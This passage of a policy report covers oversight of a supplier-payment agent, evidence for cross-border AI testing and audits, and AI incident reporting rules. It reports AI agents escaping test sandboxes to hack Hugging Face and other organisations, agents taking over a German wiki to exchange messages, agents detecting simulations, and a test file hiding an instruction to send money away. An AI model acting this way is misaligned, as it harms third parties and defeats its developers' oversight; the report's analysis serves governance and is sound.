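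Using the codes abroad would raise further questions. Suppose an Estonian agent has permission to "pay up to €1,000" and presents it to a German bank. The bank must know whether the limit applies to each payment or to the day's total, and must be able to check that the owner has not revoked the permission. If the bank checks only once a week, a revocation in Estonia could take up to a week to take effect in Germany.

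### An agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a month and wants an agent to pay them. Of these, 900 are for €1,000 or less and average €300. Reviewing every invoice for five minutes would take a person about 83 hours a month, so the company has to decide which of the agent's actions are worth that person's time.

Amount is the easiest trigger to set, but it misses the most dangerous action. Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money, yet it determines where all later payments go. The company should therefore choose its triggers by what an action makes possible and how hard it is to reverse, as well as by its value. One reasonable design is:

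| Action | Control |
|---|---|
| Read an invoice and match it to an order and a delivery | No approval; the agent can read these records but not change them |
| Email a known contact about a discrepancy | No approval; the log keeps the message |
| Pay a matched invoice of up to €1,000 to an established account | No approval, within the limits below |
| Pay more than €1,000, or pay an invoice with no matching order | One person approves |
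| Pay more than €50,000 | Two people approve separately |
| Add a supplier or change bank details | One person approves, after phoning the supplier on a number the company already had |
| Make any payment within 30 days of a change of bank details | One person approves |
| Change its own permissions or delete logs | Impossible for the agent |

The rule about recent changes deals with the thief's email. An approver who saw only the invoice would not connect the payment with the change in bank details, so the screen must also show when the details changed and who confirmed the change. The approver should see the original invoice as well as the agent's summary, because an agent that has misread the amount will repeat the mistake in its summary.

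The spending limits also need to cover sequences of payments. If the €1,000 limit applied only to single payments, the agent could pay a €9,500 invoice in ten payments of €950 without approval. The company could prevent this by also requiring approval once unapproved payments to one supplier reach €3,000 in 30 days.

Suppose 40 of the small invoices need approval for one of these reasons, in addition to the 100 large ones. At five minutes each, the 140 approvals take just under 12 hours a month. The agent pays the other 860 invoices without approval, which comes to about €258,000 a month, or about €12,300 on each of 21 working days.

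The company could cap unapproved payments at €20,000 per working day. The most it could lose through them before someone intervened would then be

maximum loss = daily limit × working days until someone stops the agent.

If someone properly checks the log every day and can revoke the agent's permissions immediately, that is about €20,000, but with weekly checks it is €100,000. The safeguard therefore depends on both the limit and how quickly staff respond, so the company should check their response time before raising the limit.

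Someone should also recheck a random sample of the 860 payments. If they examine 50 and find no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 6 per cent, so one clean month is not a good reason to relax the limits. The FSB's draft suggests defining in advance when an agent should move between forms of oversight. For example, the company might require approval for every payment as soon as the sample turns up one sent to the wrong account.

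A stricter company could follow the FSB's suggestion and keep the agent out of the payment system, so that the agent draws up payments and a person carries them out. This makes sense for a bank that handles customers' money, because the customers bear the risk and did not choose the agent. It may achieve little for this company's small invoices, because a manager who receives a list of 41 payments every afternoon will probably release them all with one click. The manager could instead use those few minutes to phone a supplier whose bank details have changed.

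### Are oversight and autonomy incompatible?

The design leaves 860 payments a month that no person approves, and some people would not call that human oversight. They argue that oversight means someone can examine an action and prevent it, so any action taken without approval escapes oversight. But an agent is useful because it acts without waiting for anyone, and each approval it has to wait for makes it less autonomous. On this view, no company can keep a promise to provide a fully autonomous agent under full human oversight.

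The argument is correct if oversight means approving each action. The common reply is that people can oversee an agent by setting its limits, watching its overall results, and answering for what it does. The FSB's draft calls the most general form of this oversight "human-in-command" and considers it suitable for highly autonomous systems. The draft holds the institution and individuals ultimately accountable, even if machines do most of the monitoring. An interviewee in Scientific American likewise argues that people must take responsibility for agents because people create them and assign their tasks.

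IMDA's distinction between autonomy and action-space strengthens this reply. The supplier agent can decide without supervision how to match an invoice, in what order to work and when to ask a question. But its overseers have restricted its actions, so it cannot pay €60,000 or change a bank account on its own.

The reply works less well when nobody can say in advance which actions are dangerous. IMDA describes computer use agents, which can do anything a person could do with a computer and browser. A company can list the risky actions in a payment process, but it would struggle to list everything that might go wrong when an agent has a browser and a vague goal. For such an agent, the sensible choice is to narrow the task or the access until someone can write that list.

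Accountability is also a weaker safeguard than limits. It gives managers a reason to choose limits carefully and makes clear whom a victim can sue but, unlike a limit, it does not stop a payment. A manager who answers for thousands of actions without the means to influence them is a scapegoat. The officials who put overall accountability above the human in the loop are right only if the accountable person can change the agent's permissions and sees enough of its results to know when to do so.

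Good limits on an agent may not satisfy the law when it makes decisions about individuals. Suppose an agent runs a company's recruitment within well-chosen limits, and a manager reviews its overall results every week. That may be good oversight of the agent, but under the ICO's draft guidance, every rejection the agent makes alone is still a solely automated decision. Rejected candidates also have no remedy as simple as that of a supplier who is paid the wrong amount and can send another invoice, which is a good reason to require a person's approval before each rejection.

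## Testing, documentation and audits that other countries can rely on

A company that has put sensible limits on its payment agent may still have to convince a bank or regulator abroad that those limits work. It might send technical documents, test results, an audit report or a certificate. Each of these supports different conclusions, and good evidence from one country can still leave out the fact a regulator in another country most needs.

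### Four kinds of evidence

Laws and standards do not share one set of definitions, but these meanings keep the terms apart:

- **Test:** a procedure that gives a system chosen inputs under set conditions and records what it does.
- **Evaluation:** a judgement about a system's abilities or risks, made for a stated purpose from tests and other evidence.
- **Audit:** an examination of whether a system or organisation meets stated criteria.
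- **Certification:** a formal statement by an independent body that something meets specified requirements, usually for a limited period.

Suppose the Canadian company tests its hiring tool by running 500 old applications through it and comparing the scores with those given by experienced recruiters. If the company then concludes that the tool is good enough to shortlist office staff, it has made an evaluation. An auditor might check whether the company retests the tool after every update, as its own policy requires. The company could pass that audit with a poor tool, as long as it had run the tests and recorded the bad results.

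| What a foreign regulator must know | Test | Evaluation | Audit | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact model, settings and instructions | Whether later changes undermine the conclusion | The versions and period the auditor examined | Which changes end the certificate |
| Method | Tasks, scoring rules, number of attempts | Why these tests suit the purpose | The criteria and the sample of records | The standard and its edition |
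| Language | Languages of the tasks, and who translated and graded them | Languages the conclusion covers | Languages in which the company tested | Languages within its scope |
| Access | Whether testers saw only outputs or also the model's inner workings | Evidence the evaluator could not see | Records, staff and systems open to the auditor | What the certifier checked itself |
| Independence | Who ran the test and who paid | Who could change or block the conclusion | Who chose the auditor and could dismiss it | Who supervises the certifier |

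A product's name doesn't reliably identify its version. The Canadian company could replace the language model inside its tool and keep selling the tool under the same name. A test from March would then describe a version that is no longer sold in June.

The choice of what to count also affects a result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from a group of government testing bodies, uses hiring as an example. An employer may care most about recall, the share of suitable candidates that a screening tool finds, or precision, the share of the tool's selections who are suitable. Suppose 200 of 2,000 applicants are suitable. With a strict cut-off, the tool selects 150 people, 120 of them suitable, so its precision is 80 per cent and its recall 60 per cent. With a lower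 cut-off, it selects 400 people, 180 of them suitable, so precision falls to 45 per cent and recall rises to 90 per cent. A company could truthfully advertise the tool as having either 80 per cent precision or 90 per cent recall. A regulator that wants to protect applicants should ask for recall, because the strict cut-off rejects 80 suitable people and the lower one rejects 20.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. They want these evaluators to be independent, meaning that the companies neither own nor govern them, have no other significant business with them, and do not tie their pay to what they find. Evaluators should also control what they publish, and they should disclose what access they had. That disclosure would help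 a foreign regulator a great deal, because a finding of no dangerous capability means little if the evaluator had only two days and a chat window to test the model.

### What the present regimes produce

In the EU, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, and those whose models pose systemic risk must also evaluate those models. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter report to the Commission's AI Office on each model the chapter covers. They normally use qualified outside evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable. They have to publish only a summary of these reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

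According to the network's guide, an appendix to the code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside test conditions) and reproducibility (someone who repeats the work gets the same result). A foreign regulator would want evaluations to meet much the same requirements.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

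Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers of most systems on the Annex III list, including recruitment tools, will assess their own compliance and sign a declaration. A Korean official who asked the Canadian company for an "EU certificate" for its hiring tool would receive the company's own declaration instead.

California and New York rely on disclosure. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers of frontier models must publish their approach to managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can apparently comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Regulators anywhere can read these documents, although California lets developers remove trade secrets and details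 that could endanger security.

The US federal government prefers to test models before release, by agreement with their developers. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Aruba Today's *U.S. to assess new AI models before their release* describes these as renegotiated Biden-era partnerships. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), June's executive order also lets companies submit a model for voluntary review up to 30 days before its public release.

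Thirty days is a maximum, so some reviews may be much shorter. A developer may also keep changing a model during that time, so that the version customers get differs slightly from the one officials tested.

Access granted to one government does not extend to others, so the European Commission had to negotiate its own. PPC Land reports that the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to the company's Mythos model the day before Trump signed the order.

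### The White House accord's auditors

In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Under the accord, an "independent external auditor" would assess whether each company's internal controls are working (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A committee of each company's board would review the auditors' reports.

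The accord had no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some with the government's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an auditor, form a team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

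An audit needs criteria, but the companies may hire their auditors a month before they settle the standards. If each of the six companies then writes its own standards, clean audits would show that each had followed a different set of rules. A foreign regulator would need both the standards and the audit reports, but the published commitments do not require the companies to release either.

The word "independent" is also open to interpretation. A large accountancy firm that sells Google other services might count as independent under the accord but would fail the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other business. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law, and real audits would at least show legislators what auditors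 can check.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 countries took a different approach in 2023, under Japan's presidency, by agreeing a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD runs the framework through which organisations report on how they apply the code. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the questions follow the code's 11 actions and cover topics such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. The first round opened in February 2025 and produced 25 reports. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page from a digital policy group, still counted 25 reporting organisations on 4 May 2026.

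The OECD launched a simpler version on 28 May. According to the OECD (2026), the new form asks model developers, application developers and deployers the questions relevant to their roles. This helps anyone comparing safeguards. In the hiring example, the firm behind the language model, the Canadian company and the employer would fill in different parts, and a reader could see which of them claimed to have tested what. The form also covers AI agents.

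By the end of May, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version. They included OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google were not among them, although both had pledged to join the first round, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

CADE also notes that the OECD does not treat participation as an endorsement or certification. The reports are organisations' descriptions of their own practices, so they are most useful for deciding what to ask next. For example, if a developer reports that it tests its models in many languages, a Korean official can request the Korean results.

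| Regime | Who examines the model or system | What a foreign regulator can see | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The provider, outside evaluators under the code, and the Commission if it chooses | Usually a summary at most | Duties binding; code voluntary |
| California and New York | The developer | Published reports, with some details removed | Binding; New York's from January 2027 |
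| US pre-release review and CAISI agreements | Government testers | Whatever the US decides to share | Voluntary |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | No promise to publish | Voluntary |
| Hiroshima framework | No outside examiner | The organisation's own report | Voluntary |

### What happened when institutes tested together

Before governments rely on each other's tests, it would help to know whether their testers get the same results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has been working on this since November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. After a meeting in San Diego, the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement" and "evaluation". The UK has become its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations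 driven forward*.

According to NIST, members tested a model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, in the first joint exercise, then documented their methods and discussed how the differences affected the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports on the second exercise, in which members translated 6,000 prompts and tested two models in ten languages. The automated scores looked fairly similar across languages, but according to Singapore AISI, people who knew the languages found errors in the automated grading. A regulator with only the scores might have concluded that the models were equally safe in all ten.

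The third exercise tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking. For the first, members translated 156 tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

Some tasks openly asked the agent to do harm, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, for example a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agents used simulated tools. Two language models judged the full record of each agent's actions, and human annotators then labelled the same records.

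The larger of the two agents behaved acceptably in 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, with an average of about 46 per cent. The smaller one did so in 14 to 35 per cent, with an average of about 23. Results were slightly better in English overall, but not for both agents, and no language was consistently safest. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates the first publication of the results to July 2025, so both models are now old, and the lessons about method remain more relevant than the scores.

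An agent could fail a task without doing harm, by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to use the tools. A "pass rate" of 23 per cent therefore does not mean that an agent did harm in the other 77 per cent of tasks. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. An official who saw only the pass rate could conclude that an agent was dangerous when it was merely bad at carrying out tasks.

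The automated judges were unreliable too. One disagreed with the human annotators in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One task asked an agent to transfer money from stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, but in Mandarin both were stricter, so a regulator could not correct the scores by subtracting the same amount in every language.

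Translation itself caused errors. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool that held the records, the agent could not find that person and its score would fall. Seah and colleagues also ran each combination of model and language only once, and caution that a difference of 2 percentage points is about three tasks. For a pass rate of 46 per cent on 156 tasks, the usual margin of error is about 8 points either way.

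In the hacking strand, the British, Australian and EU testers gave two other models ten attempts at each task. On one set of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 of them in some attempts and failed them in others, and for the second model the number was 39. Such tasks make the number of attempts very important. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of success each time, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is

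1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97.

Two laboratories could test the same model on the same task and correctly report very different results. The model might usually fail on a single attempt but almost always succeed at least once in many attempts. For a hacking risk, the success rate over many attempts is often more relevant, because an attacker can keep trying.

Other differences mattered less than the testers expected. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, and more randomness in the output reduced only one model's success. The choice of task set mattered most. If later tests confirm this, foreign regulators could tolerate small differences in settings and focus on which tasks a laboratory used and how it counted successes.

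The network's July 2026 guide, which draws on some of this experience, recommends that evaluators apply the same scoring rules to every model they compare and check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample. Evaluators need not always give every model the same prompt, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. But the guide covers only automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and how to interpret results, which a foreign regulator would find hardest. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's members plan to work on agents next.

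### How to make a crosswalk

A crosswalk, which maps the requirements of one framework to those of another, helps an official see which foreign requirements a test's evidence meets. At the United Nations session in July, the Japanese government adviser Yoichi Iida described work with Singapore and other ASEAN countries to map the Hiroshima framework against ASEAN's framework for advanced AI models. He said they had found some gaps but many more similarities, and that social or cultural differences could explain many of the gaps.

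The number of matches between two frameworks depends on how closely the mappers look. Two frameworks that both ask for "transparency" match in wording, even if, as in Syed Ahmed's example, one calls for an explainable model and the other for system logs. Ahmed told the session that an AI model can quickly produce a first draft of a mapping, but that people need to build a shared map of the individual controls for it to work from. That map would also have to include related laws, such as the GDPR and the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance.

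To make a usable row, the mapper has to specify the exact text and edition on each side, then break each requirement down into who must do what, for whom, and with what proof. The mapper then checks whether proof that satisfies the first side would also satisfy the second, and vice versa, because the answers can differ.

Take the hiring tool and Ahmed's example. Suppose the Canadian company has a report that shows how each factor raises or lowers an applicant's score, which it prepared to meet the ISO requirement. In the AI Act, Article 13 requires instructions that let deployers interpret and use the output, and Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. The report could form part of the instructions. It cannot replace the logs, because it explains how the tool works in general and does not record what happened to a particular applicant in June. The row would look like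 this:

| Requirement | ISO standard, as Ahmed reads it | EU AI Act | What the ISO evidence covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency of a hiring tool | The model must be explainable; proof is a report on what drives the scores | Articles 12 and 13: automatic logs and instructions for the employer | Part of the instructions | The logs, and the rest of the instructions |

Conversely, a company with perfect logs could show when the tool scored someone and what the score was, but perhaps not why, so it would still need the explanation. A crosswalk that just ticked "transparency" would hide both gaps.

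This row needs the number and clause of the ISO standard before anyone relies on it, because ISO has several standards on AI and Ahmed did not name the one in the example. It also needs a date, because standards and laws change.

### Should countries accept each other's results?

Mutual recognition would reduce duplicate testing. If five countries each test the same model, five teams of scarce specialists answer much the same question. Governments also have reason to cooperate. In November, they acknowledged in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone.

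Countries can recognise each other's tests without having identical laws. Trade agreements often let a laboratory in one country test products against the rules of another. Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, a Korean body could in principle check a medical device against the Act's requirements if the EU had an agreement with South Korea. The testers would need to know EU law, but South Korea would not have to adopt it. This model suits products that already need an outside assessment. It does little for hiring tools, most of which will have no outside certificate to recognise.

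Secrecy is a more serious obstacle for frontier models. The US tests for covered models are classified, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the government would not comment on whether it planned to publish even the framework for the reviews. A foreign government that accepted an American result would therefore do so without knowing what the tests measured. Governments could solve part of this problem by exchanging information confidentially. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under agreements that guarantee its protection, but the US would also have to be willing to share.

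Some test details should stay secret. Questions about biological weapons could help someone build one, and if test questions become public, developers may train models on them, which raises scores without improving the models. Canada's AI safety institute therefore recommends what AISI's summary calls "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would publish their purpose and method but withhold dangerous data and ways of breaking a model's safeguards. This is reasonable, although it makes the work harder to reproduce. Two institutes that trust each other could address this by each writing secret questions on the same subject and comparing the results.

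Unequal capacity raises a question of fairness. Costa Rica's minister told the United Nations session that American institutions had produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 from Chinese institutions and 13 from the rest of the world. The US had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. The minister argued that countries with the most computing power have more say over which risks and languages testers examine. Even if an agreement were mutual on paper, a country with no testing body would accept other countries' certificates and issue none. China is not in the network, so the network's common methods would not automatically apply to tests there.

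Smaller institutes can still supply what richer ones lack. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third joint exercise, and every language needed fluent speakers to check it. A regulator that cannot afford to test a frontier model could contribute a good set of tasks in its own language and ask for the results as a condition of recognition. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify the decision their work will inform, then start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

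The best reason to go slowly is that the tests themselves are weak, which full disclosure and equal budgets would not fix. Lee Tiedrich, in the OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that current evaluations often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world. In the third joint exercise, some agents showed signs of detecting that they were in a simulation. A certificate would reduce such uncertain results to a pass, and regulators abroad would not see the uncertainty.

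Governments could start by recognising narrower claims. Suppose a British laboratory tests the hiring tool on 1,000 English tasks and gives a Korean authority the exact version tested, the tasks and the tool's full outputs. The Korean authority could regrade 100 of the outputs by its own criteria. At ten minutes each, this would take about 17 hours. If it agreed with nearly all the British grades, it could accept the English results and spend the rest of its budget on tasks written in Korean. If it disagreed with 25 of the 100, it would discover the difference in standards before relying on the results.

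## Incident reports: what must be reported, to whom and how fast

Testing can't find every fault before an AI system goes into use, so governments also need to learn from failures. The company involved is usually the first to know about a failure and may prefer to keep quiet. The EU, California and New York therefore have laws that require companies to report the most serious failures. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Lawyers still disagree about whether any of these laws required the companies to report these incidents.

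### Hazards, near misses and incidents

The most widely shared definitions come from the OECD. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws to write them:

- **AI incident:** an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights or other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment.
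- **Serious AI incident:** an incident with graver harm, such as a death, a serious violation of human rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **AI hazard:** an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.
- **Near miss:** an event that could have led to an incident but didn't. The OECD counts near misses as hazards.

Suppose an update makes the hypothetical hiring tool mark down everyone who has taken parental leave. This is a near miss if a recruiter notices before any rejections go out, and an incident if the employer rejects people in breach of discrimination law. Many small incidents can together count as a serious one, so 300 such rejections might qualify even if one would not.

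The OECD also counts harm that occurs while a company is still developing a system. Its definitions have no legal force, and each country can decide what it considers serious.

The EU's AI Act uses similar wording to the OECD's, but its definition is broader. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident includes an infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights, and the infringement itself does not have to be serious. Read literally, this could include a single unlawful rejection caused by the hiring tool. The EU's definition is also harder to apply, because a provider would have to conclude that its own product had led to a breach of the law, which is much more difficult to recognise than a death.

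### Triggers, recipients and deadlines

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | Authorities in the member state where it happened | Immediately after the provider establishes a likely causal link, and at most 15 days after it learns of the incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In practice from December 2027 for hiring tools and other Annex III systems |
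| EU: AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | In force |
| EU: code of practice | The same | The same | First report within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary |
| California: SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | In force |
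| New York: RAISE Act | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| China: cybersecurity incident rules | A cybersecurity incident above a set severity, with or without AI | Cyberspace authorities; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | 4 hours for most operators, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | In force |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | No specific duty to report single incidents; operators of high-performance AI need a system for handling them | The ministry receives the results of their risk management | None | In force |
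| Japan: AI law | No duty to report, though the government can look into cases of harm | None | None | In force |

California and New York define a critical safety incident identically. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
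- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

A developer could therefore lose control of a model without having to report it to either state, as long as nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive the developer.

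The two states' deadlines differ much more than their definitions. Under the California provision, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives developers 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

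Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that a model has deceived its staff and attacked another company, and that the event clearly meets every definition. The developer must report to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. The first report under the EU code is due by Saturday 6 March, and California's is due by 16 March. The developer could write one report for all three, but it would have to be ready by the New York deadline.

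The EU code makes an early report easier by letting the developer add to it later. A signatory sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity works in much the same way. Important organisations send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report a month later.

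### When agents leave the test environment

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own models, which had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking abilities. On 31 July, Anthropic said its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, as Fortune (2026) reported.

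These events fit the OECD's definition of an incident because they harmed other organisations and the definition covers harm from developing AI systems. The OECD's monitor, which gathers incidents from the news, lists the OpenAI event as an incident because it harmed property (*Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*, 2026). An AI system wrote that explanation, and the monitor's entries are not the OECD's official views.

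California law probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident don't apply, because the harm was far too small or of the wrong type. The fourth is deception by a model that demonstrates a materially increased risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage. The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have been using every available means to finish the task without trying to hide it. The increased risk is even harder to show than the deception.

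KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026) gives another reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is more convincing, because the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking, with no attack on a real company in its design. OpenAI's better defence is that the event did not meet the other conditions.

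New York's reporting duty had not taken effect in July, but an identical event in 2027 would raise the same questions there. By contrast, California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, KQED notes. If an agent stole customers' personal data, the hacked company might have to tell the public about an attack that the agent's developer could keep secret.

**The European Union.** Article 55 is more promising than Article 73, which covers high-risk systems and whose duties have yet to start in practice. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and both companies signed the code of practice, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The code's five-day reporting deadline explicitly covers cyberattacks and runs from the moment a company learns that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face case, that was days after the victim had detected the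 attack.

The main obstacle is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach therefore likely falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that, by OpenAI's account, the main driver of the breach was an internal research model it had never put on the market.

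The Commission could cite two provisions in reply. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents did reach the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned these attacks.

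The exemption therefore looks strong for a model that has never been on the market. It is much weaker for a model already on sale in the EU, because further tests do not come before its release. One of the OpenAI models in the test was GPT-5.6 Sol, so whether it was already on sale in the EU at the time could matter a great deal. The Commission would also have to show that the harm was serious enough.

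### What the Commission has done

The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, two days before it gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On 9 October, its scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, according to the Commission.

By then, the Commission had begun sending formal requests for information to developers of the most advanced models. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them.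 Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered this insufficient. The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any organisations based in the EU.

As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter suggested the Commission might treat the events as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That approach would not depend on a duty to report, but the Commission would still have to overcome the research exemption.

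OpenAI has filed a report on a different event, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the takeover happened in the spring and that the Commission would not say when the report arrived. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". The phrase allows time for difficult investigations, but people can disagree about how long is too long.

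### Do reporting duties discourage candour?

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed the attacks publicly and now face possible investigations. Other developers may conclude that they should disclose less. In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Laseter warns that regulation could unintentionally discourage voluntary reports and leave governments and industry less informed. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress cited the incident when they introduced a bill that would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down.

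The objection is a good reason to protect people who report, but not to rely on voluntary reporting. KQED points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers to have disclosed such failures, though others may have had them too. As Arnold and Llerena observe, a voluntary system exposes the companies that share information to more scrutiny than those that don't. Requiring all companies to report would reduce this disadvantage. It would also help to penalize companies more reliably for failing to report an incident than for the incident itself. New York does this in part, with penalties for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to report an incident, and up to $3 million for later ones.

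Near misses need different treatment, because a company can easily overlook them or decide that they don't count. Reports of them can also be the most useful. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's finding that it had failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. None of the AI laws in the table clearly required OpenAI to report those signs. Reporting them might have led other developers to check their own tests before anyone was harmed.

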